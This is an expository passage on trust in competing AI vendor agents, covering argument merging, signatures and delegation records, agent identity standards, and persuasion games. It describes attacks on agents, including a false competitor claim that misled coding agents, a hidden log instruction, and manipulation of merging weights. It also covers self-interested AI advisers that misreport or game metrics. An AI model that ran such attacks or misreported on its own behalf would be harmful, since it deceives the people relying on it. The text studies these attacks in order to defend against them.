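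Several agents may make the same point in different words. Gorur and colleagues merge two arguments if both support, or both attack, the same statement and their similarity is at least 0.5, as measured with an embedding model (which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers). They give the merged argument the average or the maximum of the original weights. Without merging, an agent could raise the weight of an attack from 0.4 to 0.64 by making it twice.

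The tests used 2,923 claims from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, with six models. Giving a model relevant news abstracts often helped, especially for Mistral on the Metaculus claims, where accuracy rose from 61% to 79% in one configuration. Combining agents gave mixed results. In one setting on the Good Judgment Open claims, Gemma scored 57% alone and Llama-3 75%, while their merged graphs scored 76% with averaged weights and 78% with maximum weights. In one setting on Metaculus, Llama-3 scored 81% and Mistral 61%, and their merged graphs scored 61%. Three agents combined often scored higher than two of the three did individually, but didn't always beat the best one. A second layer of arguments often reduced accuracy when the agents used different news sources.

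None of these agents had a stake in the answer, and Gorur and colleagues leave misleading and biased sources to future work. A vendor's agent could exploit the merging rule. If the rule averages weights, the agent could halve the weight of a damaging argument by repeating it with a weight of zero, and if the rule takes the highest weight, the agent could give its own arguments a weight of 1. To prevent this, the organisation would have to set the weights itself or base them on checked evidence.

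Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose ranking rival options with graphs that have weights on the links as well as the statements. In their medical illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. They want rankings to meet certain principles, for example that options with identical evidence should rank equally and that extra support should never lower an option's rank. The second principle gives a self-interested agent a reason to submit every favourable argument it can think of. Yin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing formulas keep a ranking stable when weights change slightly. If they don't, a slight change may be enough for a vendor to win a close tender.

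### When the reader misreads

The program that turns messages into data can misread them even if every agent writes clearly. In the cheap-talk experiment described above, the first version of the analysis took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line relating these numbers to the true states. That worked while the models sent plain figures. After the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, some messages read "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on the same scale.

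The mistake reversed a central finding by making GPT-5.5 look unable to state the equilibrium. At the lowest bias, the model stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program gave it an information score of 0.170 and detected only two intervals. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a separate rule for each type of message, the score was 0.540 and the program detected six. The faulty analysis was internally consistent, so no check within it could have exposed the problem. The researchers found the mistake by searching the raw messages for stated intervals and comparing these directly with the correct ones, without using a fitted model.

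Another version of their program relied only on embeddings and rated the same informative messages as almost meaningless, because embeddings did not preserve the numbers' values. Merging arguments by embedding similarity may have the same weakness, and could treat "B reverses 6%" and "B reverses 16%" as one point.

In the tender, "15%", "0.15", "3 in 20" and "85% successful" could all describe C. The organisation should keep the original sentence beside each record, use a separate rule to convert each format, and ask the vendor's agent to confirm the result. It should also spot-check any program that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker already in production accepted 291 of 302 answers that lacked support. A stricter method accepted 41 of them, but also rejected more of the supported answers.

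### What a fixed form leaves out

A form has fields only for what its designer thought of. If B's engineers built the organisation's current system, that may matter more than the difference between 6% and 2%. The form can therefore include a free-text field, and when one vendor raises something relevant, the organisation can ask the others about it too. Adding fields in advance for every possibility can make a form too demanding for people to use. Mittal points to the schemes of the 2000s for describing web services, which few people adopted because they demanded so much formality.

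Vendors will also work towards whatever the form measures. C could lower its reversal rate by turning away difficult databases, or by leaving a failed migration "paused" until the reporting period ends. Mittal concedes that providers may learn to look reliable without being reliable, and that choosing favourable tests can mislead even when every published result is genuine. The organisation can make this harder by defining a reversal by what the customer experiences, such as any return to the old system within 90 days, and by asking how many jobs the vendor declined or left unfinished. It can also hold back some questions until the pitches have arrived, so that C's agent has to answer from records it had no chance to tailor.

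## Tying each claim to a speaker entitled to make it

C's agent has reported "30 of 200, or 15%". If an auditor later finds 45 reversals, C could reply that its agent never sent that message, or that somebody changed the number on the way. The organisation therefore needs proof of who made each claim. It also needs a rule about who may claim what, because a message that is really from C can still say something false about A.

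### From a statement to a responsible party

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Software reduces the message to a hash, a short value that changes if any character of the message changes. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

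The signature connects the statement to a key. A credential, a signed statement from a party the organisation trusts, can connect that key to C's agent and the agent to C. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats the link from action to agent and the link from agent to principal as separate, and a legal proceeding needs both.

If both links hold, the organisation has non-repudiation, which classically means that a party cannot later deny having sent or received a message (Keita and Homan, 2026, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*). For C's claim, non-repudiation requires that only C could have used the private key and that a third party can repeat the check. A password that C shares with the organisation would not be enough, because the organisation could have written the message itself. To prove receipt, the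 organisation would have to sign an acknowledgement.

Many companies fail the first requirement. Users often give agents their passwords. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, says this undermines non-repudiation because the records can't distinguish the agent from the user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (long passwords for software).

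Signatures can also protect C's job logs. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry no longer matches the hashes that follow. But if C holds the key that signs the log, C can sign a log it has invented. Keita and Homan face the same problem with researchers who report their own results, and they would give the key to an independent service that observes the computation. Let $R$ be the record of what the service observed, and let $R^*$ and $\sigma^*$ be the record and signature that the author later presents. They require that

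$$\Pr\big[\text{Verify}(R^*,\sigma^*)=1 \ \text{ and }\ R^*\neq R\big]\le \varepsilon_{\text{sig}}+\varepsilon_{\text{hash}},$$

where the terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero.

The K-Veritas system also registers failed and interrupted runs, so an author can't present only the best one. A similar service could have stopped C from counting only its completed migrations. It would not record migrations that C carried out elsewhere, and a tampered operating system could feed it false data.

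### One claim through two delegations

Suppose B's agent delegates the counting of B's reversals to an analytics firm's agent, which delegates the reading of the log files to a hosting company's agent. The hosting company's agent reports "9 of 150", and the figure passes back through the analytics firm's agent and B's agent to the organisation.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three ways of recording such a delegation path. In each, the software that runs an agent, rather than the agent itself, signs a record of what the agent released. The record contains a hash of the output, the name of the company running the agent, an expiry time, its depth in the path and a reference to its parent, the party that delegated the task.

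In a signed list, each record includes a hash of the parent's record. Nobody can then quietly remove the analytics firm from the path, as they could if every company signed only a record of its own work. In a Merkle chain, each record includes one hash calculated from all the records so far, which allows short proofs about a single earlier record. Only the child signs the link to its parent in these two designs, while in a co-signed graph the parent signs it too.

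The difference matters if a thief steals the hosting company's private key and wants to ruin B's bid. The thief writes "60 of 150" and names the analytics firm as the parent. A signed list or Merkle chain requires a correct hash and the hosting company's signature. The thief can calculate the hash from the earlier records and produce the signature with the stolen key. The organisation's software then accepts the false figure as the product of a task B commissioned.

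In the co-signed graph, both companies must sign

$$\tau=\big(\text{label},\ H(v_P),\ v_C\big),$$

where $H(v_P)$ is the hash of the parent's record and $v_C$ is the child's record, including the hash of its output. The label prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. The thief cannot produce the analytics firm's signature on a $\tau$ that contains the false figure, so the organisation's software rejects the record. This assumes that the analytics firm doesn't automatically sign whatever the hosting company sends it.

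| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Name any company as the parent | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's | Change the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Forge a link between the two | Accepted | Accepted |
| One company's | Rewrite that company's own latest records | Accepted | Accepted |

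Liu and Yu prove the result in the first row, that the thief has a negligible chance of success against the co-signed graph and is certain to succeed against the other two designs. They also ran 30 live tasks in which one agent delegated to another and a small language model wrote the output. All 30 co-signed paths passed verification, and the average task took 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without records. The main practical drawback is that the parent has to be online, because a delegation fails if the parent refuses to sign or doesn't answer.

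If the key was secret and the software worked properly, a valid signature shows that a particular company's software released the exact words of a claim. It does not show that the claim is true or that nobody manipulated the agent. If an instruction hidden in a log file makes the hosting company's agent report "0 of 150", the software will still sign the report.

### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

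Usable standards already exist for identifying a single agent inside a company. NIST recommends SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user or company grant software limited access. NIST describes consumer agents as harder to identify, because a business has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. Work on credentials that tie such an agent to its user is at an early stage.

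Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a recipient verify a chain of delegations through several agents. The Model Context Protocol leaves identity out of its scope. Agent2Agent can protect an agent's card with a signature but relies on other protocols for authorisation.

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposed combining existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's working group on workload identity is now developing this approach under the name AIMS, and that two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. The IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco also included an exploratory session on tracing delegation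 between agents.

NIST is at a similarly early stage. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking how companies might identify agents at all (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

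The organisation can set the rules of its own tender, so it doesn't have to wait for these standards. It can register one public key for each vendor before the tender opens and reject any claim without a matching signature. In an open marketplace, nobody controls entry this way, so a vendor with a bad record might register again under another name.

### A false sentence about a competitor

Signatures would not stop C's agent from writing "A has stopped supporting databases like yours" in its own pitch. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this kind of claim on coding agents choosing a software package from a public registry. In their main example, the package connreef has 69 times as many weekly downloads as the package poolwarden, and its latest release is 14 months newer. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in its own package description that connreef is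 frozen and that poolwarden is its maintained successor, and the agent installs poolwarden.

The publisher used its own account and gave the agent no instructions, so the usual defences have nothing to detect. Louck and colleagues examined twelve of these defences. Some check whether a text came from a permitted source, some measure how strongly it influenced the decision, and some check whether the resulting action serves the user's goal. Here the source is permitted, descriptions are supposed to influence the agent, and the user asked for a package.

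The main tests used 72 cases, made from 24 pairs of packages in four registries. Each pair appeared in three versions, which differed in how strongly the registry's own data favoured the honest package. With no defence, the false sentence misled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in all 72 cases.

Showing the agent who was speaking made no difference. Louck and colleagues rewrote every description as a quotation from its publisher, and the attack still succeeded in 72 of 72 cases. The agent repeated the attribution, then reasoned as if the claim were established. A warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. In a separate test, the attack succeeded in 69 of 72 cases even with a valid signature, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

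Only three attacks succeeded when the false sentence itself was enclosed in a stronger label stating that the claim must not determine the choice. In those three, the label backfired because the agent mistook it for an official warning about the honest package.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether the speaker has standing to make the claim. Let $s$ be the speaker, $u$ the subject of the claim and $p$ the kind of fact it asserts. The claim is admissible if

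$$s=u\quad\text{or}\quad s\in\text{Authority}(p),$$

where $\text{Authority}(p)$ is the set of parties that the platform has designated for facts of that kind. Poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden. It may not declare connreef frozen, since it is neither connreef's publisher nor a designated authority on the matter. The rule makes no use of what is true, so nobody has to find out whether connreef's developers have really stopped work.

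The registry already records who published each description. A language model, GLM-5.3 in most of the tests, reads the text to identify what each claim is about, and applying the rule then takes only a lookup. If the check flags an entry, the software removes the offending sentence and the agent chooses again.

The check flagged all 72 attacks. It also flagged six of 645 pairs of genuine packages and product listings (0.9%). Some of these contained real claims about competitors, such as one package's statement that it "runs faster" than another, and two were flagged because of overlapping names. A second model had a similar rate, but the two models agreed on only two of the eight entries that either flagged. A platform would therefore have to measure the rate on its own catalogue, and shouldn't rely much on any single flag.

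Removing flagged sentences stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and changed none of 348 honest choices. Deleting every description stopped all 131 but changed 40 of the honest choices.

Rewording the false claim didn't help the attackers much. A model that knew how the check worked wrote 30 templates for the claim, and 27 passed every time. But the templates were so hedged that they rarely persuaded the agent. Louck and colleagues tested 29 of them on it, and they changed only 6 of 348 decisions. Attributing the claim to an anonymous third party preserved most of its persuasive effect, but the check flagged it in all 72 cases.

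Across thirteen further models, the false sentence succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%), with results ranging from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. After the software removed the sentence, the agent still chose the attacker's package in 44 of those 426 cases (10.3%). Some agents chose it even when they saw no description at all. Correcting for this, Louck and colleagues estimate that the attack survived in about 7% of cases. They had predicted that it would survive on at most one model, but it survived on seven, or on five after the same correction.

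The attack's success also depends on what the agent can verify. In a shopping test where the agent had to choose by star rating, false claims about a competitor's rating changed only 4 of 59 choices. But in the package tests, 45 of 72 attacks succeeded even when the user told the agent to decide by two fields it could read. The agent would correctly report which package had the newer release date and then install the other one.

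The standing rule does not catch false claims that speakers make about themselves. The strongest published attack of this type, ToolHijacker, promotes the attacker's own tool and passes the check. C's false "2 of 200", the lie that matters most in the tender, would also pass. The rule also misses attempts to change the criteria. If C's agent writes "Careful buyers judge a migration by the share of records transferred intact", the sentence is not about any vendor, so there is no standing to check.

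### When the warning is true

Suppose C has left 20 failed migrations "paused" to keep them out of its figures, and A knows this because it later took over several of those customers. A's agent tells the organisation. The warning is true and important, but the standing rule removes it just as it would remove a false one.

Louck and colleagues consider this the most serious risk of using their check. Their example is a developer who warns that another package contains a vulnerable component. They suggest designating recognised security teams as authorities on vulnerabilities, so that the teams' warnings pass the check and a competitor's do not. This works if one of those teams knows about the defect, but in the tender, A may be the only party outside C that knows about it.

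The organisation could instead use A's warning as a reason to investigate. Its software would withhold the sentence from the model that compares the vendors and send it to a neutral tester with access to C's job logs. If the tester found the 20 paused migrations, it would report them under its own signature, as an authority the organisation had designated in advance. The organisation could then use A's information in its decision without having to trust A.

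This takes time and money, and A could abuse it to delay C by sending many accusations. The organisation might limit each vendor to a few warnings, or charge for those that prove unfounded. Some claims also can't be tested. Job logs can show whether C paused a migration, but not whether connreef's developers intend to abandon it, and no other test can establish that either.

An easier option is to turn the warning into a question for every vendor: "How many of the migrations you began in 2025 are neither complete nor reversed?" C's agent then has to make a signed claim about C. It may still lie, but the false number would be attributable to C, and an auditor could refute it.

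### Accountability without a public name

A former engineer at C might also know about the paused migrations, but she may not want C to find out who reported them. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) raises the broader worry that identifiers meant to make agents trustworthy could let different services combine what they know about the person behind an agent. An agent's instructions can reveal even more than browsing does. A flight request, for example, might show that the traveller has a medical condition and is secretly going to a job interview. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

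He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system that aims to keep agents anonymous to businesses but traceable by the courts. It splits the link between agent and person across two government agencies:

1. The engineer proves her identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for her, but not her name.
2. The State Information Center links this number to her agent's public key and issues a credential showing that a verified person is responsible for the agent.
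3. Her agent presents proof of that credential when a service demands it. The service can keep the proof as evidence, but it learns neither her name nor the reference number.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to disclose the number, and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

Neither agency can identify the engineer on its own. He et al. call this split-knowledge binding and acknowledge that the protection is institutional rather than mathematical. Both agencies belong to the same state, and the software can't prevent an improper trace if the state compels both of them. The State Information Center can also tell when several agents belong to the same person, though not who that person is. If an agent creates sub-agents that share its key, the signatures don't show which of them acted.

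Cryptographers have designed systems that allow tracing only if a set number of independent parties cooperate. Although He and colleagues concede that these systems resist abuse better, they expect that the state would appoint the parties in practice. They think the choice of system should depend on whether people have more to fear from businesses or from the state, and that no country should adopt a system like theirs if its courts cannot restrain the authority that does the tracing. The group includes staff of the State Information Center and of the registry that issues the agents' addresses. They wrote before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and report no results from actual use.

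Even a perfect version of the credential would prove that a real person is responsible for the engineer's agent, but not that she ever worked at C, so the organisation couldn't tell whether she is in a position to know about C's migrations. A second credential could confirm her employment without giving her name, but C would probably have to issue it.

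## Evidence from competing advocates

A credential can show that C's agent speaks for C, but the agent can still sign a false figure. The agent has less room to mislead if it can withhold evidence but not forge it. Suppose an independent auditor examines every vendor's job logs and gives each vendor a signed certificate stating its failure rate. C can keep its certificate private, but it cannot change the number. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) uses the term "persuasion games" for situations like this, in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence buyers.

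### What silence reveals

Suppose vendors' failure rates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 15% or 20%, all equally common. If every vendor kept its certificate private, the organisation would assume each had the average rate, 10.6%. A 2% vendor would then gain by showing its certificate. Once it does, the average among the silent vendors rises, which gives the next-best vendor even more reason to disclose.

| Rates still silent | What the organisation assumes about a silent vendor | Vendor with most to gain by disclosing |
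|---|---|---|
| 2%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 10.6% | 2% |
| 6%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 12.75% | 6% |
| 10%, 15%, 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 15%, 20% | 17.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | None |

At the end, a vendor that stays silent does no better than if it showed a certificate that reads 20%. The organisation learns every failure rate without paying for it, whereas with cheap talk all five vendors would have written "2%". This argument is known as unravelling, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

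Unravelling stops early if a silent vendor may simply have no evidence. Suppose that half the vendors at each level have never had an audit, and that they cannot prove this. Certificate holders at each level then make up 10% of all vendors. If the 15% and 20% vendors hide their certificates among the vendors that have none, the organisation's estimate for a silent vendor is

$$\frac{0.5\times10.6+0.1\times15+0.1\times20}{0.5+0.1+0.1}\approx12.6\%.$$

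This is an equilibrium, because a 10% vendor prefers to disclose, while C, at 15%, prefers to stay silent and have the organisation assume 12.6%. The organisation assumes the same figure for reliable vendors without a certificate, so they look worse than they are. C would disclose again if fewer than about 18% of vendors lacked a certificate. The organisation could therefore restore unravelling by admitting only vendors that have had an audit.

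A similar problem arises when the organisation doesn't know how much evidence an agent has. C's agent can cite three satisfied customers without revealing how many others complained. *Strategic Argumentation* models a decision maker who can verify the arguments of a possibly biased expert, but not how many arguments the expert has. In this model, a biased expert always exaggerates in favour of its preferred option but still discloses some unfavourable arguments.

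### When competition can replace scepticism

Unravelling can happen without competition, but only if the buyer draws the right conclusion from silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between informed parties can make up for a buyer who fails to draw that conclusion.

| Decision maker | Interests of the parties | Effect of competition |
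|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences | Any | May be unnecessary |
| Unsophisticated or poorly informed | Strongly opposed | Can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge |
| Unsophisticated or poorly informed | Not opposed enough | Generally insufficient |

Competition can also help an unsophisticated decision maker who is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, Milgrom and Roberts find that the decision maker needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism.

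Opposed interests help because each fact then has a party who wants it disclosed. Suppose a naive organisation assumes 10.6% for any vendor that shows no certificate. C stays silent, but if A has a copy of C's certificate, A gains by showing it. The organisation then learns the truth without asking why C was silent. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if every possible state of the world has a party who wants it known.

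Two things can go wrong in the tender. A may have no evidence about C, so its hostility to C doesn't help the organisation. The vendors may also have a shared reason to stay silent. If all three use the same transfer tool and it sometimes corrupts old records, none of them gains by saying so. The organisation will find out only if it knows enough to ask for the tool's test results and treats a refusal as a sign of a problem.

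### Why advocates search harder

In the cases so far, the vendors already had their evidence. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that when someone has to look for the evidence, an organisation can do better with two partisans than with one neutral investigator.

Suppose the organisation can migrate now, cancel the project or run a small pilot first. News that the old software will soon lose support would favour migrating, and legal restrictions on moving the data would favour cancelling. The pilot is best if both kinds of evidence turn up, or neither does. The organisation cannot see how hard anyone searches, so it can tie pay only to the decision. It cannot pay an investigator when the pilot is chosen, because one who did no searching would also earn that money.

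A search for one kind of evidence costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$. An investigator who receives $w$ whenever the organisation migrates or cancels earns it with probability $x$ after one search. After two searches, it earns $w$ only if exactly one succeeds, which has probability $2x(1-x)$. The second search is therefore worthwhile only if

$$w\,x(1-2x)\ge K .$$

Now suppose two advocates search, and each receives $w$ only if its own side prevails. If the other advocate searches too, each needs

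$$w\,x(1-x)\ge K .$$

With $x=0.4$ and $K=$ €1,000, the investigator's second search raises its chance of payment from 40% to 48%. To make that search worthwhile, the organisation would have to offer €12,500, and would pay €6,000 on average for two searches that cost €2,000. Each advocate's search raises its chance of payment from zero to 24%, so offering each advocate about €4,170 is enough, and the organisation pays the two a total of €2,000 on average. If $x$ is one half or more, no payment of this kind can make the investigator search both sides, because evidence for one side would too often cancel evidence for the other.

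The investigator could also hide evidence. If it found both kinds and showed only one, it would still receive its €12,500, and the organisation would wrongly skip the pilot. This would happen 16% of the time. With two advocates, each would show its own half and the organisation would choose the pilot.

But advocates also suppress evidence. If the advocate for migrating finds legal restrictions, it will not report them, and the organisation will hear of them only if the other advocate finds them too. An honest investigator on a fixed fee would have reported them. Advocates therefore make most sense when the organisation can neither observe its agents' effort nor count on their honesty. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, adds that the choice of investigator depends on how much discretion the decision maker has, and that parties with a direct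 stake should gather the information when that discretion is wide.

Presenting evidence can also be burdensome, for example if a vendor has to remove customers' names from its logs before an outsider reads them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that an agent may then disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, and that adding agents can leave the decision maker worse off. If concealing evidence is burdensome instead, each agent's disclosure can encourage the others to disclose.

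### When competitors reveal less

Competition can reduce disclosure even when disclosure costs nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either publish a test that shows every consumer whether its drug would work well for them, or publish nothing. The table shows the share of consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2.

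| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both published, because the cautious consumers would start to buy. But a company that publishes alone loses the 80% of undemanding consumers for whom its drug turns out not to work well. Each company does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. A cartel would publish both tests, so consumers here learn less under competition than they would under collusion.

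The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, since each would gladly publish those results. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version. They call an environment "Blackwell-connected" if each party, whatever the others reveal, can by itself raise the total information to any more informative level that the parties could reach together. Competition can never produce strictly less information than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if the environment has this property. If all the parties also have access to the same tests, adding parties or making their interests more opposed cannot make the least informative equilibrium less informative. When their interests are strictly opposed, every equilibrium reveals as much as possible.

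The tender fails this condition because each vendor can open only its own logs. The organisation could come closer to meeting it by providing a sample database and letting any vendor's agent request a public trial of any vendor's software. A would then request a trial of C's software, which C would not request itself.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the parties choose their tests simultaneously, before they know the results, and that tests cost nothing. If the parties take turns instead, one may disclose nothing for fear of prompting further disclosures. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can bury another's evidence under useless messages. AI agents can produce thousands of pages at almost no cost, so the organisation would have to limit the length of submissions.

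### Competition among misaligned models

An AI adviser with its own agenda may be of little use when it has no competitors. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that sees a string of $n$ bits and a user who tries to guess them. The user wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible, while the AI wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible. The AI commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the user knows the rule. If the user would get $R_0$ bits right on average without help, the rule that is best for the AI gets the user at most $(n+R_0)/2$ right on average. The AI therefore at most halves the user's average number of errors, and it doesn't help at all if the bits are independent.

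Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether several misaligned AIs could together do as much for a user as one aligned AI. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility, between 0 and 1, from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be agent $i$'s utility. Their condition is that some weighted combination of the agents' utilities comes close to the user's. For non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and some constant $c$,

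$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y .$$

In the paper's example, a doctor consults three AI models, each sponsored by a different drug maker. Each model's utility depends on the patient's recovery, plus an extra $b$ if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the models' utilities is $u+b/3$ whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes. Because $b/3$ is the same for every drug, the constant $c$ removes it, so the average is aligned with the doctor with $\varepsilon=0$, even though no single model is.

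The average works only because all three models also care about the patient. Vendors that care only about winning the contract do not meet the condition, because a weighted sum of their payoffs is the same whether or not the chosen vendor's migration fails. The organisation could change this with a penalty proportional to its loss from a failed migration. At a fixed price, the sum of the vendors' payoffs would then fall whenever the organisation's did. (The weights might have to add up to more than 1, which two of the three theorems below allow without any change.)

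Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, which differ in how the user deals with the agents.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Guaranteed utility in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the agents and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned agent could lead the user to the best action | What an aligned agent would provide, minus $2\varepsilon$ |
| Consults all the agents, reports beliefs honestly, and chooses at random with higher odds for better actions | The user's information and the agents' information are substitutes, so having one makes the other less useful | The best possible, minus $2\varepsilon$, an estimation error and $\ln(\text{number of actions})/\lambda$ |
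| Evaluates all the agents, then uses only the best one | None | What an aligned agent would provide, minus $2\varepsilon$ |

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the user favours better actions. The first and third guarantees have nearly the same proof. Suppose one agent switched to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned agent. The user would then do at least as well as with an aligned agent, and the result would be the same whichever agent switched. In equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so

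$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{switch}}[U_i]\le\mathbb{E}_{\text{equilibrium}}[U_i]\quad\text{for every } i .$$

Multiplying each inequality by $w_i$ and adding them up gives the same inequality for the user, up to an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on each side. The user therefore does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with an aligned agent.

The second guarantee is much weaker in practice because the estimation error shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With ten possible actions and $\lambda=20$, the conversation must last about $10^{27}$ rounds before the formula limits the loss, apart from $2\varepsilon$, to a quarter of the utility scale. A real user might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

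The agents have to respond to one another, because hearing both sides is not enough. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge follows this advice and earns 5/3 on average, instead of the 2 that correct verdicts in every case would earn.

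All three theorems assume that developers fix their models' behaviour in advance, that users know this behaviour and draw the right conclusions from it, and that the developers reach an equilibrium. The last assumption is demanding. Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier results by Hossain and colleagues that finding an equilibrium between several persuaders is computationally intractable in general. The theorems also assume that every agent has the same information, but A's agent has never seen C's logs.

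The experiments mostly tested whether the weighted combination exists. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They then rephrased the prompt 100 times to simulate 100 imperfectly aligned agents. The best weighted combination's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single agent's. A second test used the average human rating of each film as the user's utility. There, the error was 71% lower, or 75% lower if the weights did not have to add up to 1. Combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

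These results are encouraging, but $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all actions and states, so it can be large even when the average error is low. In a separate simulation without language models, Collina and colleagues computed the equilibria directly, using up to six agents and small tables of utilities. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second agent helped considerably.

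The scheme fails if all the agents share a bias. Suppose every drug maker's model adds $s$ to the value of any prescription, relative to sending the patient home. Every weighted average then includes all of $s$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $s/2$ and the guarantee allows a loss of at least $s$, however many models the doctor consults. Collina and colleagues also show that, if each agent's utility is an independent draw centred on the user's, a large enough group of agents will almost certainly satisfy the condition. For ten actions, ten states, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, 415 agents are enough. Models trained on similar data are unlikely to have independent errors, and their average would converge on the shared bias. In the film experiment, the simple average of the 100 agents was worse than the best single agent, which suggests that their errors did not cancel out.

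### When honest questionnaires are not enough

According to the revelation principle, a questionnaire with honest answers can achieve anything that any other procedure can. The principle can fail under partial verification. As Heckett and Conitzer explain in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), this means that the true state of the world limits what an agent can report.

For example, suppose a vendor can choose which customers the auditor contacts, and can use this to make its failure rate look up to ten percentage points lower than it is. B, whose true rate is 6%, can then report 2%. C, whose true rate is 15%, can report 6% but not 2%. The organisation wants to admit A and B to the final round and exclude C. To admit B on an honest report, it must admit any vendor that reports 6%, and C will then report 6% too. The organisation does better by admitting only vendors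 that report 2%. It then gets the finalists it wants, but only because B misreports its rate as 2%, which C cannot do.

The usual proof fails at the step where software exaggerates on the vendor's behalf. The software would turn B's honest entry of 6% into a claim of 2%. But C can also enter 6%, and the software would then make the 2% claim that C could not make itself. In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont found that the principle still holds if C can pass for A whenever C can pass for B and B can pass for A. Heckett and Conitzer note that the best rules are generally easy to compute where the principle holds and tend to be hard where it fails.

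### Choosing a winner when both sides have evidence

Heckett and Conitzer study a contest in which each side can truthfully cite evidence and only wants to win. In their example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, one economist can cite 32 that support her side and the other can cite eight, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. He has time to check only four cases from each. Both can supply four good cases, so checking them doesn't help him work out which side has more support.

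He can still find out which economist has more examples by asking for a kind that is harder to find in a small set. He might announce that he prefers examples from countries whose names have seven letters. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have four that fit.

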